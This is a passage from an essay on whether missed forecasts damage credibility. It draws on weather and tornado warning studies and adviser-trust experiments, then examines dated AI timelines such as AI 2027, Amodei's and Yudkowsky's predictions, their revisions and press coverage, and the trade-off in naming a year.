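Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality. Adding the probability to the 20% advice raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of the students' decisions from $1,050 a night to $991. Trust also rose, but the increase was only marginally significant. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the researchers as calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings.

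Stating a probability can also discourage precautions. In earlier experiments with the same task, LeClerc found that when the chance of a freeze was between about 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, even though salting was the better choice. So a forecaster who honestly gives a low probability may keep people's trust and still fail to get them to take precautions.

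The salting experiment could not fully separate the effect of false alarms from that of misses, because fewer of one meant more of the other. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) avoided this problem in an online experiment with members of the British public, reported in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*. Participants received 500 points in each of ten seasons and said how many they would spend on protection against an extreme climate. Each season came with a forecast probability, and a probability of 60% or more also triggered a warning. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive accurate forecasts, forecasts prone to false alarms or forecasts prone to misses. Over half of the warnings in the false-alarm group were likely to be wrong, compared with just over a quarter in the accurate group.

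People who had experienced more false alarms paid less for protection when they next received a warning. This cry-wolf effect was small compared with the effect of the forecast probability. Even people with a poor forecaster paid more when the stated risk was higher. People who had experienced misses paid more whether or not they received a warning, which suggests that the experience made them more careful in general.

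### Tornado warnings

Field studies of tornado warnings involve higher stakes than experiments played for points, but researchers cannot randomly assign families to counties with bad warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) points out that the warnings give no probability, although the chance of a tornado varies within the warned area. If forecasters mean "there is a 25% chance", their warnings could be perfectly calibrated even though 75% are false alarms.

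Four studies of tornado warnings reached conflicting results. Simmons and Sutter compared deaths and injuries across areas with different false alarm rates (*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, 2009). Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within weeks of a tornado or warning and asked what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). Ripberger, Silva and colleagues asked people how they would respond to a hypothetical warning (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015). Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed residents of twelve southeastern states, where most tornado deaths occur (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019).

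| Study | Evidence | Official share of false alarms | False alarms as people perceive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Casualties, 1986–2004 | One standard deviation more: 12–29% more deaths, 14–32% more injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 interviews after 17 events, 2008–2010 | Higher share, less protective action | No effect on action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Regional survey | Partly explains perceptions | More perceived errors, less trust and weaker intended response |
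| Lim and colleagues | Four online surveys, 2016, about 4,000 people | No effect on action | Higher perceived share, *more* action |

Trainor and colleagues found a large effect. They estimated that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher in a county lowered the odds that a household took any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. But they urged considerable caution. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and women, white people and people over 65 were overrepresented.

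In their results, people's own estimates of how often false alarms happened had no detectable effect on what they did, and were barely related to the official figures. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, though in most of these places more than half the warnings were false. Lim and colleagues also found that people in the Southeast underestimated the rate, guessing on average that 39% of warnings were false when the official average was about 87%. It is hard to see how a failure rate can change behaviour if people don't notice it. They may have a sense of the rate without being able to put a number on it, or the official figure may be correlated with something else about the county that affects behaviour.

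Hembach-Stunden and colleagues argue that the second explanation is a problem for observational studies in general. The quality of warnings differs from place to place, and so do income, the underlying danger and attitudes to risk. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for other influences on casualties, but they had no direct record of whether the people who died had ignored a warning.

Lim and colleagues' null result is also inconclusive. The counties they studied averaged only about a dozen warnings each over five years, so a single tornado could change a county's percentage of false alarms by eight points. For about 30% of participants, that percentage was 100%. Such a noisy measure, with so many participants at its maximum, could easily hide a real effect. Lim and colleagues also asked people about a tornado they remembered, which might have happened long ago, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked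 about one from the previous few weeks.

One likely reason people who perceived more false alarms took *more* action is that acting on warnings made them more aware of the false ones. Someone who goes down to the cellar at every siren will remember the wasted trips, while someone who sleeps through them may not know that a warning was false. Differences in what the studies measured also matter, since deaths, remembered actions and intentions needn't change together.

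Lim and colleagues also asked people how false alarms affected them. The most common changes in feeling were more relief and gratitude, and anger did not detectably change. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% said it would make them more critical. People probably gave answers that made them look good. But when participants explained why they had once failed to act, almost three times as many said the storm had not seemed a threat as said they had doubted the alert.

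Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes in Georgia. The survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond, in contrast to the common claim that false alarms make the public complacent, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the sixteen people who died were in two parks of manufactured homes without storm shelters. Survivors can't tell us what the dead were thinking, and 23 people are a small sample. Even so, their accounts give reason not to infer disbelief from inaction. Historians make that inference when they conclude from a cut in AI funding that the funder thought AI impossible.

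People also interpret failed warnings differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as a funnel cloud that never touched the ground. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of these thought forecasters had lied. People with more trust in their local forecasters also believed false alarms were rarer. So trust seems to affect what people count as a failure, as well as being affected by failures.

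### Confident advisers who turn out wrong

Experiments on witnesses and advisers can show whether a confident forecaster loses more trust than a hesitant one, which the tornado studies cannot, because tornado forecasters all issue the same kind of warning. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, had people judge testimony in mock trials. Confident witnesses were more credible at first. After an error came to light, witnesses who had been sure of the mistaken detail lost more credibility than those who had been unsure of it, and could end up less credible than them. A rational listener would do much the same, since a witness who was sure and wrong has shown that their certainty means little.

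*Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found the same penalty for advisers, but only when people learned how accurate the advice had been. If that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether they were right or not. People were also less interested in paying to check a confident adviser.

These two results fit the early history of AI fairly well. Listeners in 1957 could not yet check a ten-year forecast, so at first confidence would have helped Simon more than caution helped Shannon. When the date arrived, the penalty should have fallen mainly on those who had been most certain. But the experiments concern the reputations of individuals. They don't show that Shannon would have suffered for Simon's mistake, as would have to happen for a few people's missed dates to discredit a whole field.

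### Trust in the source and belief in the event

These experiments and surveys measured people's trust in a source, or their willingness to act on its next warning, for events they already knew were possible. An Oklahoma resident who stays in bed during a siren may doubt that a tornado is coming tonight, or think the forecasters too quick to warn, but still knows that tornadoes happen. Students in the salting game likewise knew that roads freeze. The studies are therefore good evidence that failed forecasts can damage a forecaster's credibility, but almost no evidence on whether they make people stop believing that the forecast event is possible.

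People who receive repeated forecasts and see the results can learn, at least roughly, how often the forecasts are right. The students received 60 forecasts and learned the result of each one. A person living in the Southeast might hear a dozen tornado warnings in five years, and some of those would come true. Nobody could learn how often forecasts of human-level AI were right, because every deadline that had passed was a miss and the rest were still open. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly points out that AI experts necessarily have no track record in predicting artificial general intelligence, which makes their forecasts hard to calibrate.

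When a speaker has no known success rate, listeners may rely on their general impression of the speaker, and a single conspicuous miss could then matter more than it does with weather forecasts. Or they may give vague, distant forecasts so little weight from the start that a miss barely affects their view. The weather studies can't show which is more common.

The study by Caviola and colleagues comes closest to the subject, but it measured what AI researchers feared before giving a warning. None of the experiments described here showed people a dated AI forecast that had failed. A direct test would first ask people whether they thought a certain machine was possible, then show them an expert's forecast of when it would exist. Some would learn that the date had passed without the machine, and all would answer the first question again. Half of all participants should also see an argument that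 the machine is possible, one that does not depend on the expert's word. If the missed date lowered belief as much in that half as in the other, people would be treating the failed forecast as evidence against an argument that did not depend on it.

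## Dated warnings about advanced AI and how they were received

Nobody has run that experiment, but recent forecasts are a rough substitute. Several people who warn about advanced AI have published dated forecasts, which newspapers have reported widely, and some have since revised theirs in public. Most of these people have short timelines, meaning they think AI will likely match or exceed people at most intellectual work within a few years.

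The dates that come up most often are from three sources. The first is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues. The second is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and warns about the technology it builds. The third is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for about two decades that AI could kill everyone. Critics still bring up dates he gave as a young man.

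In the table, a median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of the event. The most likely year is the single year with the highest probability.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Kind of date | Standing, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, by 1999: nanotechnology arrives by 2010 and wipes out humanity by default | Probable, no number | Latest date | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: his team's AI passes human level between 2005 and 2020 | No number | Most likely 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
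| Amodei, October 2024: "powerful AI" as early as 2026 | "Could" | Earliest date | Cannot be missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | No number | Expected date | Missed for software as a whole |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | No number | Expected date | Due within months |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025: superhuman AI during 2027 | Under 50% by the end of 2027 | Most likely year | Not yet due |
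| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level office jobs go within one to five years | "Could" | Range | Open until 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's group, November 2026: AI can replace all human AI researchers during 2027 | Over 50% | Median | Not yet due |

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, describes the next few years as a story. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming, then its research, and during 2027 builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Humanity dies out in one of the story's two endings.

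The group considered 2027 the most likely year. On the day of publication, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The group kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". The post suggested treating the story as roughly the 80th percentile for speed among the futures they considered plausible.

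A forecast's most likely year and its median year can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, gives several years of median AGI forecasts by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies a shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

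| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

None of these median dates has passed, so neither man has missed a date for AGI. Over the whole record, both men's dates have moved decades earlier, although their 2025 revisions alone could fairly be compared to McCarthy's change from ten years to "five to 500".

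Many of the scenario's smaller predictions can now be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. They had expected the best model to score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. They predicted OpenAI would reach a $500 billion valuation in June, and it did so in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion.

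Forecasters who grade their own predictions can grade them generously. One critic pointed out that the measure most important to Lifland and Kokotajlo's story, how much AI speeds up the writing of AI software, was only 17% of what they had predicted, while figures such as data centre construction raised the average. They had acknowledged that this measure was behind. They also paid another critic $500 for finding mistakes in the model behind their dates.

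By August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. It conceded that the mid-2026 chapter, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power, looked like a miss. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group tried to get the most important points right and then filled in details that it knew were individually unlikely. That is a sensible way to write a scenario, but readers can't easily tell which details are meant as forecasts.

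The largest revision came in November, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario on the measure where it had lagged most.

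All of them then forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

There are good reasons to be cautious about so quick a change. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research and give no reason to think that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else, which is where people with longer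 timelines usually disagree. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. Tom Davidson, whose model of repeated failures appeared earlier, was more impressed, writing in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had expected.

If 2027 ends without AGI, a reader who was 95% sure that AGI is possible and who had accepted the group's highest figure, a 65% chance before 2028, should still be 86% sure that it is possible (0.30/0.35). With the group's lowest figure, 35%, the reader should be 92% sure. The miss would be much stronger evidence against the models that produced the dates than against the possibility of AGI.

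Since August the group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI companies going as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow down and the predicted events don't happen in 2027, that will be little evidence against the forecasts. The condition is reasonable, but it gives the forecasters a possible excuse, and outsiders will have to judge whether any slowdown was large enough to explain the delay.

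### Amodei's dates

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. By powerful AI he meant, roughly, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work alone for days or weeks. Anthropic was firmer in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, Amodei was more guarded again, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away.

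Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's forecast so that people can check it, and puts the chance that it comes true at about 6%. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but faults the prediction for being imprecise and having no intermediate steps. Redwood works on AI safety, so one group that takes the danger seriously is openly doubting another's date. The forecast period has a few months left.

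Amodei made one prediction with a very short deadline. In March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. By September this was not true of the software industry as a whole. He had not specified whose code he meant, and AI does now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a generous judge could call his prediction early. But a general audience like his would naturally have taken him to mean code in general.

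Amodei also fits the usual story poorly because his company sells the technology. A listener can discount a near date as advertising and lose very little belief in what AI could do when the prediction fails. The same applies to other AI company heads. *AI 2027* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which gives them until about 2030.

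### Yudkowsky's early dates

Ben Garfinkel, who himself works on AI governance, has made the most careful use of missed dates against a present warning. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) responded to Yudkowsky's view that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, is virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky, because his record in forecasting technology was at best fairly mixed and he tended to hold dramatic views with too much confidence.

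Two of Garfinkel's examples include predicted dates. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and, by default, to cause human extinction. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Another example, from a 2008 debate, includes no predicted date. Yudkowsky was then very confident that one project would leap far ahead of the rest of the world without needing much computing power.

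Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he finished the nanotechnology essay. His age weakens the example, since few people's opinions at twenty are a good guide to their judgment at forty. The forecast about his own team is stronger evidence, but mostly about his method, because nobody today expects a handful of people with modest computers to build AGI.

Garfinkel's argument depends on trust in the forecaster. Garfinkel accepted that deferring to experts is reasonable for people who know little about AI or have not examined the arguments. Yudkowsky's record should make those people believe him less. His present claim has no date and concerns what would happen if somebody built advanced AI.

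The replies mostly accepted that Yudkowsky is overconfident but disagreed about how to account for it. One commenter thought it wrong to give him less weight than cautious researchers who make few original claims. The commenter preferred to correct for his overconfidence and then take his worldview seriously, because a person's reasons can be valuable even when their probabilities are wrong. Another asked why nobody had listed the option of deferring to his actual views. Others answered that being an unusually original thinker doesn't make someone's probabilities reliable.

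Correcting the percentages while keeping the reasons seems right for someone with time to study them. It is less helpful to an official who wants one number, and Garfinkel was writing about numbers. He later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. He never argued that the missed dates made AI safe, so his essay is an example of missed dates lowering trust in a person by roughly the right amount.

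### Forecasts that came too late

In the past few years, forecasters have also expected AI advances to come later than they did. A record that included only predictions that were too early would repeat the mistake of collecting only the founders' boldest quotations.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) gives the older doubling time as around 210 days. Someone extending that older trend from March 2025 would have expected about seven hours by now. The gap is large, though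 the comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks.

A computer can check the answers to these tasks, and the results are much weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster in 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering, but that speedup, too, was mostly in programming and mathematics.

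Specialists have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In July 2022 Lifland admitted that he and the crowd of forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. On 14 January 2026 a METR researcher published forecasts for the year, and the following month wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a similar error. Its author had expected time horizons to be about 4 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's own tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. Kokotajlo's group inferred a speed-up from METR's report to which even the group's fastest model had given less than a 4% chance.

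Forecasts in the largest surveys moved in the same direction. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2060, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year later, 2,778 researchers answered the same question, and the date moved up to 2047, as Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The shift shows that researchers as a group came to think 2060 was too late, though it doesn't prove them right, because no such machine exists yet.

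Some sceptics have been plainly wrong. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however powerful the model became. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what would happen to the object. LeCun's argument rested on what he thought text leaves out. Like Kasparov's remark about chess, it was not based on anyone's missed deadline. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn top marks on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A on his latest exam that March.

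These errors show that predictions about AI are not always too early. They are poor evidence of which side has been wrong more often, because they aren't a random sample, many concern the same few advances, and people write more readily about outcomes that surprised them than about predictions that came true.

### August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people who had expected a large advance were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong." This is the clearest case of an official using a supposedly failed forecast as evidence against the warnings.

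Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted a text by Sacks with approval. Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were developing different strengths. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the situation "Goldilocks". He also called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

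Sacks was treating the main recent forecasts as failed before their dates had passed. The take-off in *AI 2027* was at least sixteen months away. For 2025, the scenario had impressive but unreliable agents, and rivals three to nine months behind the leader, much like the competition Sacks described. Amodei's warning about office jobs was less than three months old and covered the period up to 2030.

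Sacks did have a point against one version of the warning. Years of close competition are evidence against Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a single project would suddenly pull away from everyone else. But how a take-off would happen is a separate question from whether advanced AI is dangerous, and several companies racing each other could also be dangerous. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes Sacks as qualifying his opening line by adding that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

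People with short timelines had a more measured response to the same events. Greenblatt had thought that models might reach time horizons of eight hours by then, and they had not. But he calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024, so progress had been somewhat faster than before, though without a very large jump. Kokotajlo discussed it with him that month and moved his own median to the end of 2029, about a year and a half later than before. That looks like a proportionate response to a disappointing model, unlike the verdict "wrong".

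Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would feel less urgency about preparing for advanced AI because people now believed a slowdown was inevitable, even though progress was still rapid. That belief was a poor forecast, as METR's measured doubling time has since fallen further.

It is hard to say how much urgency was lost. Sacks had a background as a technology investor and worked for an administration that already wanted American companies to move fast with few restrictions. He did not say he had once believed the warnings and changed his mind. He may have used GPT-5 as an occasion to say what he already thought, much as Lighthill used a list of broken promises. The public was disappointed by a product and by the company that had promoted it. OpenAI's marketing differs from a safety researcher's forecast, but people who don't follow the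 field closely may not distinguish between them.

### The moved date in the press

A few months later, news outlets reported that the *AI 2027* group had changed its dates. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Inc reported that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was now changing his timeline. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the group as "backpedaling" and wrote that it had thought fully autonomous coding was likely by 2027.

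AI Futures Project complained that these reports contained serious errors. Inc, The Guardian and the Daily Mirror implied that the group had been confident about 2027, which it never was. Several papers compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median, which made the change look much longer than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that the group's website had produced from Lifland's estimates.

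The group shares the blame because it put the year in the title, gave the medians far less prominence, and did not add a note to the introduction explaining the difference until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. When a reader warned that people would treat a quiet revision as proof that "ai doesn't work", one of the team replied that they were worried about this too, but that renaming the scenario seemed to have serious drawbacks.

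The journalists misunderstood the statistics and exaggerated the change, but they correctly presented it as a change in timing. eWeek told its readers that the most dramatic risks had not vanished and might only be delayed, and the headlines likewise gave a later date for the danger. Some readers surely concluded that the whole thing was nonsense, but the headlines can't show how many.

People who follow the subject closely responded differently to the November revision, which went in the other direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected their reactions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thought that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that others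 were overreacting. He wrote that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that people should prepare for both fast and slow AI progress in 2027.

A year of dates moving back and forth had evidently not destroyed the forecasters' credibility with this audience, but it is a small audience that already took the danger seriously. Sceptics were still arguing their case. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published on 27 September, about six weeks before METR's report, was doubtful about self-improving AI. The best-known scenario had placed the explosion in 2027, so that deadline had not yet passed.

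### Signs of growing concern

Concern about AI has mostly held steady or grown. Other things being equal, it should have fallen if missed and moved dates had badly discredited the warnings. The Pew Research Center found in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But the figure had already reached 52% in 2023, so all of the increase came before *AI 2027* and the disappointment over GPT-5. Kokotajlo's group had also predicted that AI would quickly become a more prominent public issue, and it counts this as its biggest error because the survey it chose as its measure shows no rise.

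Politicians have gone further. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. None has become law, but the legislators who drafted them probably don't think that failed forecasts showed the danger to be imaginary.

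In the November midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

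These results don't show how much the public trusts the forecasters. A voter can want limits on data centres without having heard of *AI 2027*, or while thinking it absurd. The Democrats won for reasons that mostly had nothing to do with AI, and their victory changed which bills can pass. Models also became far more capable over the same period, which could have raised concern enough to hide a loss of trust in the people giving dates. Nobody knows how worried the public would be now if no one had named 2027.

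The evidence of lost credibility has the opposite weakness, because it comes from Sacks and the headline writers, who spoke up. Readers who saw the new date and stayed just as worried left no record. A before-and-after survey could have separated the two effects in January 2026, when the headlines announced a delay, or in April, when the forecasters moved the dates forward again. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so it would not have captured a change of mind about superintelligence in either month.

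## What the history implies for AI safety advocates

People who expect dangerous AI soon have to decide how to talk about dates without knowing how much a missed date would hurt them. The early history of AI can guide them only as far as their position resembles that of Simon and his colleagues, and the two positions differ in some important ways.

### Promises and warnings

The early researchers promised benefits and asked for money to produce them by their own methods, whereas safety advocates warn of harm and mostly ask other people to hold back. Listeners have an obvious reason to discount a promise from someone who will be paid if people believe it, while someone warning of harm would usually prefer to be wrong. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes a footnote in which Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" But the difference is only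 one of degree, because warnings can also bring attention, donations and jobs.

Wrongly rejecting a warning can do far more harm than wrongly rejecting a promise. The agencies that gave up on machine translation delayed a useful tool, but other people built it later. A government that wrongly dismisses a warning about AI might not be able to correct its mistake. That is a good reason to reject the most cautious lesson from the history, that nobody should speak until they are sure. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, when only the bluntest responses will be left. But heeding a false warning would also do harm, because it would hold back whatever good AI could do.

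In one respect, advocates are more vulnerable to missed deadlines than Simon was, because they need to convince more people. ARPA paid for AI for years because a handful of officials believed in it. Slowing AI down would take agreement among legislators, competing companies and probably competing governments. Most of those people can't check the technical arguments themselves, so, like the councillor who knew no chemistry, they have good reason to lose confidence after a missed date.

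The public may not separate companies' promises about AI from researchers' warnings either. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that MIT Technology Review's package of stories on "Hype Correction" included interviews with Hinton and others who were still worried about AI. A casual reader could easily conclude that the promises and the warnings were the same hype.

### Warnings that people act on

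A warning can look false because people believed it and prevented the harm, whereas a promise attracts money when people believe it, which makes it more likely to come true.

In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent years repairing their software, and little went wrong. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, nevertheless lists this "Y2K" problem among the predictions of catastrophe that proved wrong. That view has some support, because some countries that had done much less repair work also had few failures, but nobody can now measure how much harm the warning prevented.

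Acting on a warning lowers $q$ in the formula for a missed date, so a year without the predicted harm is weaker evidence against the danger. But then anyone whose warning didn't come true can claim to have prevented the harm. That claim is fair only if they said beforehand what action would prevent or delay it, and somebody then took that action. An advocate who says now that only a halt to the largest training runs would delay disaster past 2028 can't credit a minor reporting rule if no disaster has happened by the start of 2029.

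Warnings about AI can also persuade more people to build it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online discussion that included Yudkowsky, one participant recalls a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The speakers took short timelines seriously but asked for confidentiality because they feared that others would learn that AI was important without learning that it was dangerous. A warning that gives a near date seems especially likely to have this effect, since investors can also infer from it when they might get their money back.

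### Naming a year

A named year gives listeners a reason to act now and a claim they can check later. Yudkowsky complained in the same discussion that the title *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility for short-term gains. Another participant replied that people who really expect AI so soon should say so loudly, so that others treat the problem as urgent and the forecasters can "stand corrected when it doesn't happen". A third doubted that the exact year mattered, arguing that if AI still looks like an ordinary technology at the end of 2027, a title with 2029 in it would not have helped, and if AI clearly looks like more than that, nobody will hold the title against the group.

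A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that naming a year, compared with giving the same warning without one, gains $g$ if the event happens by then and costs $c$ if it doesn't. If the event has probability $p$, naming the year pays on average when $pg$ is greater than $(1-p)c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Naming the year is worthwhile at any probability above 20% if the gain is four times the loss, and above 50% if the two are equal. An advocate who sees a 30% chance by 2028 should therefore name the year in the first case, for an average gain of 0.5$c$, but not in the second, where naming it would bring an average loss of 0.4$c$.

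Nobody knows the gain from being right about AI, $g$, or the loss from a miss, $c$, and much of the loss may fall on people other than the speaker. Suppose that being right gains four units, and that a miss loses the speaker one unit and other advocates three. Speakers who count only their own loss will name any year with a probability above 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. If they also count their colleagues' losses, the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. McCarthy made a similar complaint about overconfident colleagues in 1974. But other people also benefit from a good warning, so a speaker who considers only their own reputation may stay silent when they should speak.

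The calculation also assumes that naming the year doesn't change whether the event happens. It would count a warning that prevented a disaster as a miss, even though that would be the most valuable kind of warning.

### Giving a probability

An advocate could say "30% by 2028" instead. This is more accurate, and it gives an official a number to weigh against the cost of precautions. But people may remember only the year. Ord writes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened.

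Even if an advocate is perfectly calibrated, seven in ten of the events they give a 30% chance will not happen by the forecast date. People who hear only the date, such as "by 2028", and not the probability will judge those forecasts wrong.

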